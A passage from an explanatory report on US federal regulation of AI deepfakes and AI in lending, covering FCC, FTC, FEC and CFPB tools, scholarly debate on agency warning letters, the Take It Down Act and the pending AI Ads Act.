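The on-air announcement would have been harder to defend. Section 317 requires stations to announce who paid for an ad, which suggests that Congress knew how to require an announcement and chose only that one. The FCC's best reply would have been that "public interest" is the kind of elastic phrase that *Loper Bright* treats as a grant of discretion. But the federal appeals court in Washington had rejected much the same argument in *Motion Picture Association of America v. FCC* (2002), which concerned a rule requiring television companies to add spoken descriptions for blind viewers.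 The court held that the FCC needed specific authority to regulate the content of programs, and that section 303(r) and the public interest did not supply it. In 2022 the same court struck down part of another disclosure rule. The FCC had tried to make stations search government databases for information about sponsors, but Congress had told them to get it from their employees and the people they deal with directly.

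The 2022 decision would not have prevented the FCC from making stations ask the ad's buyer, whom they deal with directly, but the question it wanted them to ask was not about sponsorship. On the best reading, the Communications Act probably does not authorize the announcement. The FCC has a stronger legal basis for its proposal that callers disclose an AI voice.

The deadline for reply comments was September 19, 2024, less than seven weeks before the election. The FCC did not adopt the rule, so no court had to review it. Carr became chairman in January 2025, and the agency does not appear to have taken up the proposal since.

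### Skipping the comments for good cause

The Administrative Procedure Act lets an agency publish a rule before hearing from the public if it has good cause, meaning that notice and comment would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest." The agency has to explain its reasons in the rule.

Comment is unnecessary when a change is too minor to interest anyone. The Federal Aviation Administration skipped notice and comment for this reason when it updated the name of the military unit in charge of some restricted airspace in California, in a rule published in the same issue of the Federal Register as the FTC's Impersonation Rule. Comment is impracticable when delay would be dangerous, for example if airlines must inspect a faulty part before their planes fly again. It is contrary to the public interest when advance warning would cause the harm the agency wants to prevent,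 for example if sellers would raise prices before a price freeze began.

Courts read the exception narrowly. In *Mack Trucks v. EPA* (2012), the EPA had issued an interim rule without first taking public comment so that one manufacturer could pay penalties and keep selling truck engines that failed an emissions standard. The manufacturer's competitors sued, and the court struck down the rule because the only emergency was the company's own failure to meet a standard it had known about for years.

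An agency that wanted to regulate deepfakes shortly before an election would also have trouble claiming good cause, because election dates are known in advance. The FEC, for example, had known about AI campaign ads since at least Public Citizen's first petition. A good-cause rule would be more plausible after a sudden event, such as a wave of cloned-voice calls telling voters their polling places had closed. Even then, the agency would need a statute that covered the calls, because good cause would only let it skip the usual delay.

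## Choosing a tool, changing course and turning to Congress

An agency can rarely claim an emergency, so it usually has to choose between a slow rule that binds everyone and quicker tools that bind few people or nobody. The table compares these tools using actions the three agencies took between 2021 and 2026. Most durations run from the first public step to the result.

| Tool and example | Time taken | Votes needed | Whom it binds | Protection for those who rely on it | Weight in court | Ease of reversal |
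|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory opinion (FEC) | 60 days by law, or 20 for a campaign close to its election | Four of six | Nobody outside the FEC | Immunity from penalties under federal election law | Skidmore respect at most | Easy, but past reliance stays safe |
| Case against one company (FTC and Rytr) | Three months from complaint to final order | Majority | That company | None for other companies | Almost none if the company settles | The FTC set the order aside a year later |
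| Interim non-enforcement (FTC on age checks) | No required steps | Majority | Nobody | The agency's own promise, which does not stop states | Little, if the agency relies on a reading of the law | Very easy |
| Interpretive rule (FEC on deepfakes) | 16 months from the first petition | Four of six | Nobody | None | Skidmore respect | Easy, with reasons |
| Declaratory ruling (FCC on cloned voices) | 12 weeks from the notice of inquiry | Majority, with a quorum of three | Callers, when the FCC itself enforces | Limited, since trial judges can disagree | Skidmore respect | Easy, until a court settles the meaning |
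| Policy statement (FTC on AI accuracy) | Nearly seven months from the president's order to a proposal, still not final | Majority | Nobody | None | Skidmore respect at most | Very easy |
| Legislative rule (FTC on impersonation) | 27 months from the advance notice | Majority | Everyone it covers, and the agency | Good while the rule stands | Strong where Congress delegated the question | Hard, because the agency must repeat the procedure |

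The times are only a rough guide. The FCC issued its ruling in 12 weeks because no commenter opposed its conclusion, but its August 2024 proposal to make callers disclose an AI voice has been pending for more than two years. The votes also mean different things in practice. The FTC can currently act with two commissioners, but the FEC, which also has two, cannot.

The quicker tools generally carry less weight. The FEC's advisory opinion is the exception, since it is fairly quick and, by statute, protects the person who requests it better than any other tool in the table.

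Binding rules may become easier to repeal. On October 21, 2025, the White House office that reviews regulations urged agencies to use the good-cause exception to repeal rules that are unlawful after *Loper Bright*, according to the Americans for Prosperity Foundation. But courts have read the exception narrowly when agencies used it to write rules, and they have no obvious reason to read it more broadly for repeals.

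### A cloned candidate on the phone

Suppose software begins phoning voters in the challenger's voice three weeks before a House election. It answers their questions, asks for donations to the campaign and offers a $40 hat from the campaign store. The company behind the calls has no connection with the candidate and keeps the money. None of the voters agreed to the calls.

All three agencies have authority over some part of this case. The FEC can act because election law forbids anyone to falsely claim to represent a candidate while asking for donations, as the company does. The FCC can act because the voice is artificial and the voters did not consent. The FTC can act because the company is deceiving people to sell them hats.

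The FTC's impersonation rule may also apply. It prohibits posing as a business, which the rule defines to include nonprofits that provide goods, so a campaign with a store could qualify. The rule does not cover posing as a private individual, and most challengers are private individuals. If the software imitated the incumbent instead, the FTC could argue that the company was posing as a government official.

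Within a week, the FCC could trace the calls to the phone company that put them on the network and demand that it stop. That would be fast, since its staff sent Lingo Telecom such a letter 16 days after the New Hampshire calls. The FTC could ask a federal judge for a temporary restraining order if its staff could identify the caller. The FEC could not act that quickly, even with all six members, because the law gives an accused person 15 days to answer a complaint before the commissioners can vote to pursue it.

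In 60 days, the election would be over. By then the FTC might have an injunction, and perhaps an order freezing the company's money. The FCC could be preparing a fine, but it took about eight months to fine Steve Kramer for the New Hampshire calls. The FEC could have opened an investigation if four members agreed. Its advisory opinions would not help against the company, which would never ask for one. The real campaign could request one, for example on whether it may use its own clone of the candidate's voice to warn voters about the fake one.

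Each agency could finish a case in two years. The FTC could win refunds for the buyers and civil penalties if the company had broken an FTC rule. The FCC could impose a fine, though the Justice Department would have to sue to collect it. The FEC could negotiate a penalty or take the company to court.

Two years is also about long enough to write a new rule. The FTC could extend its impersonation rule to individuals, and the FCC could require callers to disclose AI voices. The FCC has also asked whether phone companies should have to collect a name, address, government ID number and second phone number from each new or renewing customer, and ask high-volume customers how they plan to use the service. This information would help with finding the company, the hardest part of a case like this. *The FCC Strikes Against Free Speech and Privacy*, from the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, an advocacy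 group that opposes the idea, quotes the proposal.

If the candidate's own campaign runs the clone instead, nobody is misrepresenting whom they work for. The FEC treats the price of a campaign hat as a contribution, so the contribution limits apply. The FTC would have little to do. The campaign would still need voters' consent to call their cell phones. It would probably also lose the small allowance of landline calls permitted without consent if it sold hats, because that allowance covers only noncommercial calls.

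Someone could also easily design a clone that no agency can reach, however convincing it is. Suppose a super PAC puts an imitation of the challenger on its website, under the PAC's own name, and the clone falsely tells visitors who talk to it that the challenger wants to abolish Social Security. The FCC has no authority because the super PAC is not calling anyone, and the FTC has none because the super PAC is not selling anything. Election law's ban on damaging impersonation covers only candidates and their agents, and its ban on impersonation in fundraising does not apply because the clone doesn't ask for money. The challenger could sue for defamation or rely on state law.

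### Warn first, or write the rule?

Scholars were arguing about how agencies should handle unfamiliar technology well before generative AI. Tim Wu, a Columbia law professor who advised the FTC from 2011 to 2012, wrote *Agency Threats* (2011) in defense of informal threats. He meant warning letters, speeches and private meetings in which officials signal that they may act against particular conduct.

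Wu's argument depends on uncertainty. If an agency writes a rule while an industry is changing quickly, the rule is likely to last a long time despite resting on poorly developed facts, and it invites years of litigation. If the agency does nothing, there is no public oversight while the industry takes shape. A threat avoids both problems because the agency can drop it once it knows more. Wu thought threats were much harder to justify in settled industries.

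Wu's examples include a 2004 speech in which FCC chairman Michael Powell told internet providers to respect four "Internet Freedoms," including the freedom to use any application. The next year the FCC investigated Madison River, a small phone company accused of blocking internet calls. The company paid $15,000 to settle without admitting wrongdoing.

Jerry Brito (2014), in *"Agency Threats" and the Rule of Law*, used the same case, Madison River, to argue against Wu. Courts later held repeatedly that the FCC lacked authority for this kind of internet regulation, so Madison River paid for breaking a rule the agency had no power to make. Brito made a similar point about letters the FTC sent to 78 clothing retailers in 2010, warning them about rayon labeled as bamboo. The letters did not show that the FTC had evidence against the recipients.

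Brito, then at the free-market Mercatus Center, also thought Wu had posed a false choice between making law and doing nothing. An agency that lacks facts can hold an inquiry or a workshop, or start a rulemaking and abandon it. The FCC's handling of cloned voices supports Brito here, since a public inquiry led to a ruling without threats.

But that worked because the 1991 Act already covered the calls fairly clearly. An inquiry doesn't stop any conduct while it lasts, but a warning letter sometimes does. Brito also doubted that rulemaking is ever impracticable, because the law allows emergency rules. His view is hard to accept when even an uncontroversial ban on impersonation scams took the FTC 27 months.

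Nathan Cortez's *Regulating Disruptive Innovation* (2014) raised a different objection to Wu. It accepted that threats can be useful at first but argued that they become rigid over time. The FDA's approach to computerized medical devices in the late 1980s closely matched what Wu described, and it failed. The agency's informal position became outdated during a computer revolution, and agencies rarely overcome that kind of inertia without a tragedy or some other large failure. Cortez thought the FCC did better with the internet because it soon turned its early threats into binding rules and enforcement.

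Cortez therefore recommended that agencies worried about regulating too early use binding rules with time limits, or experiment with how they enforce those rules. An expiration date forces the agency to reconsider the rule. If an agency does use threats, it should use them only briefly, before moving to something binding.

Part of this has held up well. The FDA still relies heavily on enforcement discretion for medical software. An end date on the FTC's promise not to enforce its rule on children's voice recordings would probably also have made the agency act sooner. The promise stood for more than seven years before the FTC amended the rule.

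The FCC is a less convincing model now than it was in 2014. Its binding rules for the internet came and went with each new president until a court struck them down in 2025. A two-year expiry date would also be impractical for an FTC rule that takes 27 months to write. Expiry dates are more practical for the FCC, which can grant some exemptions by order after a few weeks of comments. For example, it could exempt a class of AI calls for one election cycle and then review the complaints.

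### The argument since *Loper Bright*

*Loper Bright* made binding rules riskier, which might seem to help Wu's side. Gwendolyn Savitz, a law professor at the University of Tulsa, predicted in 2025 that agencies would turn exclusively to interpretive rules, according to the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *New Article on Loper Bright, Interpretive Rules, and Sub-regulatory Guidance* (2025). In Savitz's view, agencies can no longer be confident that courts will uphold their regulations. Interpretive rules are quicker to issue and easier to update, but Savitz acknowledged drawbacks for transparency, public participation and stability. Darren Bush, a law professor at the University of Houston, generally agreed, and added that the decision has a "spirit" favoring "deregulatory whims" that a "broken" Congress cannot effectively counter.

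The prediction is too sweeping. Agencies still usually win when judges read a statute as giving them discretion, as Goodwin and Holm found, and nobody appears to have challenged the FTC's impersonation rule. Interpretive rules are no safer in court, but an agency loses less when a court rejects one. Savitz's argument fits the FEC best, since the FEC's general rulemaking power gives it little discretion over what counts as fraud.

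Other advice has aimed at helping binding rules survive in court. A post on the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog recommended that agencies present new rules as closely related to past action under the same statute, because courts favor long-standing positions over novel ones. It also suggested clauses that let the rest of a rule stand if a court strikes down one part. Such a clause would be useful, for example, if a court struck down the supplier provision in the FTC's proposed impersonation rule.

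The targets of the threats have also changed recently. The International Center for Law & Economics' *The New Jawboning* (2026) argues that the Trump administration has moved government pressure on speech from social media platforms to the companies that support them. The center, a research group generally skeptical of regulation, cites the FTC's warning letters to Apple and major credit card networks and the FCC's threats against holders of broadcast licenses. The Supreme Court had already held in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing speech the officials dislike.

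Wu's defense is weakest for political ads. If the FTC is wrong to tell retailers to stop calling rayon "bamboo," its letter does little harm. But a letter telling broadcasters to drop an AI-generated political ad could take the ad off the air before the election, without any court deciding whether the agency had the power to demand it. Uncertainty about the technology does not make that acceptable. Wu's defense is stronger for commercial uses of AI, as long as the agency has a statute that could support an actual case.

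### What the Administrative Conference recommends

The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) is more favorable to informal methods than Brito. In 2017 it concluded that policy statements are generally better than legislative rules for dealing with uncertainty and often easier for companies without lawyers to use. It based its advice on a study that included interviews with 135 people in agencies, industry and nonprofits.

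The study also explains why companies obey documents that do not bind them. Some need the agency's approval before they can sell anything. Some face repeated inspections under rules that nobody can follow perfectly, so they want a reputation for good faith. Others would be seriously harmed by an enforcement case even if they won it. Agency staff may also have an honest reason to be inflexible, because if one company gets an exception, its competitors will complain of favoritism.

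ACUS therefore advised agencies to state prominently in a policy statement that it is not binding, to avoid mandatory language, and to name the official people should ask if they want to take a different approach. An agency that accepts a different approach should publish its reasons so that others in the same position can use them.

ACUS also noted that when an agency promises to be more lenient than the law requires, the people the law protects can lose that protection just as they would if the agency had changed the rule. The FTC's statements on children's privacy fit this description. Parents had little say in the 2026 statement on age checks. ACUS suggests that agencies consider asking for comments on statements that make the law less strict, even if only after adopting them.

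ACUS did not want the government to require comments on every policy statement, because a short-staffed agency might never deal with them and leave the document in draft indefinitely. This could happen to the FTC's statement on AI accuracy, which has been a proposal since July. Companies do not know whether to treat it as the agency's view. ACUS suggests that agencies either set a date in the draft when it will be automatically adopted or withdrawn, or say clearly which drafts reflect their current thinking.

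In 2019 ACUS gave similar advice on interpretive rules and added that an agency changing one should give "due regard" to people who reasonably relied on it. ACUS's *Adoption of Recommendation* (2022) lists another recommendation on keeping guidance publicly available after it is no longer in effect.

### Sixty-seven documents in one day

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which Congress created after the 2008 financial crisis to enforce consumer lending laws, tested that advice in May 2025 by withdrawing 67 guidance documents at once. The documents dated back to 2011, the year the bureau opened. The withdrawal required no vote because the bureau normally has a single director. Russell Vought, the acting director, signed the notice.

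One of the 67 was the federal government's clearest statement on AI in lending. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to tell people why they were turned down for a loan. Congress added that duty in 1976, long before lenders used machine learning. Some lenders now use models so complex that they cannot say exactly why an applicant was rejected. The CFPB's *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022) concluded that these lenders still have to give specific and accurate reasons, and that not understanding their own models is no defense.

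The bureau argued that the statute and its main regulation apply to every credit decision, whatever technology the lender uses. Under the regulation, vague explanations, such as the applicant's failure to reach a qualifying score, are already insufficient, and the bureau's official commentary requires lenders to disclose the factors they actually scored. If a lender's model counted the age of the applicant's car against them, the lender has to say so, even if the applicant can't see why it matters.

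The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*, a list on the bureau's website, also includes a later circular on using the sample rejection forms properly and a 2024 circular on algorithmic scores that employers use in hiring. Keeping the list public is in line with ACUS's recommendation on old guidance.

The CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) gives three reasons for withdrawing the guidance. The bureau now wanted to issue guidance only when it was necessary and would reduce the burden of complying with the law. It was cutting back enforcement and had less need for guidance. It also did not think anyone's reliance on the documents was a reason to keep them, because people understand that guidance is generally not binding. The bureau called the withdrawal "not necessarily final" because it planned to keep reviewing the documents.

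In the notice, the bureau did not criticize the content of the circular on credit algorithms. In a footnote, it did criticize a 2023 opinion on fees that large banks charge for account information, arguing that the statute does not mention fees. The National Consumer Law Center (2025) is therefore almost right that the bureau did not question the content of any of the documents.

Lenders must still give rejected applicants specific reasons, because the duty is in the statute and the regulation, which the bureau did not withdraw. Those applicants can sue under the Act, and a judge would decide the case by reading the law, as in 2024. For a large bank, the withdrawal mainly changed the chance of a federal investigation.

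The withdrawal mainly hurts people who used the guidance to learn what the law requires. When a salesperson offers a small lender a black-box model, the lender can no longer point to a current federal document that explains the problem. The bureau also withdrew its four-month-old policy on no-action letters, which could reassure a company that the bureau did not intend to pursue it over a new product.

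In 2020 the bureau issued an opinion on earned wage access, a service that gives workers part of their pay early. It rescinded the opinion in January 2025 because of flaws in its legal analysis, then in May withdrew both the opinion and the document that rescinded it. Companies offering the service would have had trouble knowing the bureau's position.

The bureau addressed reliance on all 67 documents in one paragraph, which is hard to reconcile with ACUS's advice. By contrast, a campaign that had relied on an FEC advisory opinion would keep its immunity.

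### The Take It Down Act

Congress did give the FTC new power over one kind of deepfake in the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed on May 19, 2025. The act's criminal provisions forbid people to knowingly publish intimate images of someone without consent, whether the images are authentic or synthetic (Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan, *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, 2026). Section 3, which the FTC enforces, covers the platforms that host the images.

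Platforms had a year to set up a way for people to report these images. Since May 19, 2026, they have had to remove an image, and any identical copies they know of, within 48 hours of a valid request. The National Law Review's *FTC Begins Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026) explains that the duty can apply to any website or app that mainly provides a forum for user content, and that civil fines can reach $53,088.

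That is the same maximum as for breaking an FTC rule, because Congress told the agency to treat a violation of section 3 like a violation of one of its rules on unfair or deceptive practices. Congress in effect wrote the rule itself, so the FTC did not have to show that the practice was prevalent, hold a hearing or defend its authority. Congress also let the FTC enforce the section against nonprofits, which are mostly outside its jurisdiction. The duty took effect 23 months after senators introduced the bill in June 2024. That is only slightly quicker than the 27 months the FTC took for the impersonation rule, but the legal basis is much firmer.

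A week before the deadline, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson sent letters to 15 companies, including Meta, TikTok, X and Discord, reminding them of their obligations, according to the FTC (2026). The agency also opened a website for complaints about platforms that ignore removal requests. Wu would count the letters as threats, but they have none of the problems Brito identified, because a statute had already imposed the duty and set the date for compliance. Inside Privacy's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act's Notice and Removal Requirements Enter Into Effect* (2026) quotes the FTC as planning to enforce the Act "vigorously."

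The Act does not explain how alike two files must be to count as identical, so a platform could argue that a cropped or mirrored copy is a different image. The FTC can give its view, but a judge would choose the best reading. The Act also protects platforms that remove lawful material in good faith, which gives a cautious platform a strong reason to delete whatever someone reports. People who object to a lawful image may report it to get it removed.

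The Act does not cover most campaign deepfakes. Axios describes an ad in Kentucky that used AI to show Representative Thomas Massie dining and holding hands with two Democratic congresswomen and checking into a hotel with them. The ad, which its makers called satirical, implied a sexual relationship, but it would probably not count as an intimate image because the Act covers nudity and sexual conduct, not insinuation.

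### The AI Ads Act

The closest equivalent for elections is the *AI Ads Act* (2026), H.R. 9985, which would amend the ban on fraudulent misrepresentation that the FEC interpreted in 2024. Senator Adam Schiff and Representative Ro Khanna, both California Democrats, sponsor the bill, which was introduced in the House on July 30, 2026. Schiff introduced an earlier version in the previous Congress.

According to *Sen. Schiff, Rep. Khanna Reintroduce Landmark Bill* (2026), a statement from Schiff's office, the bill would extend the ban to content made wholly or partly with AI. It would also apply the ban on misrepresenting campaign authority to "all persons" who purport to act for a candidate or committee, where the present clause covers only candidates and their agents, and remove the requirement that the misrepresentation be damaging.

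By that account, it would become illegal for a super PAC to post a deepfake from a profile posing as the opponent's. Dropping the word "damaging" would address the Institute for Free Speech's complaint that the term is too vague. It would also extend the ban to flattering fakes, such as a group's imitation of a candidate it supports.

It is less clear whether the bill would ban the most common kind of deepfake ad, in which the sponsor names itself. Khanna said the bill aims to ban AI content that "deceives the public about candidates or elections." But its official title says it clarifies that the ban on misrepresenting campaign authority includes misrepresentation through AI. A sponsor who openly runs a fake video of an opponent could still argue that it never claimed to act for the opponent. Public Citizen, which supports the bill, lost on that point at the FEC in 2024. A judge would rely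 on the statute's text and give Khanna's statement little weight. If Congress wants to ban these ads, it should say that a sponsor who names itself can still violate the ban.

Another bill, the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, would ban the distribution of materially deceptive AI media about federal candidates, including in openly sponsored ads. The AI Transparency in Elections Act of 2026, introduced a week before the AI Ads Act, would instead require a political ad to state that it contains images, audio or video made with generative AI. A labeling requirement is easier to defend under the First Amendment than a ban.

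None of the three appears to have passed either chamber. They will expire when the new Congress meets in January 2027 and will have to be reintroduced. By contrast, the Senate passed a bill in January 2026 that would let victims of sexually explicit forgeries sue the people who make or share them, according to Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026). Members of both parties can support a law against sexual deepfakes without giving up anything they use in their own campaigns.

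Representative Joe Morelle of New York, the top Democrat on the House committee that oversees federal elections, told Axios before the midterms that AI in campaigns would "absolutely" be a priority if Democrats won the House. His bill would require disclosure. The president would still have to sign it, and Republican sponsors paid for most of the AI ads in 2026.

Which agency Congress picks to enforce a law matters as much as the law's wording. Congress assigned the Take It Down Act to the FTC, which can act with two members and began enforcing the act on the first possible day. The AI Ads Act would leave campaign deepfakes with the FEC, which needs four votes to open a case.
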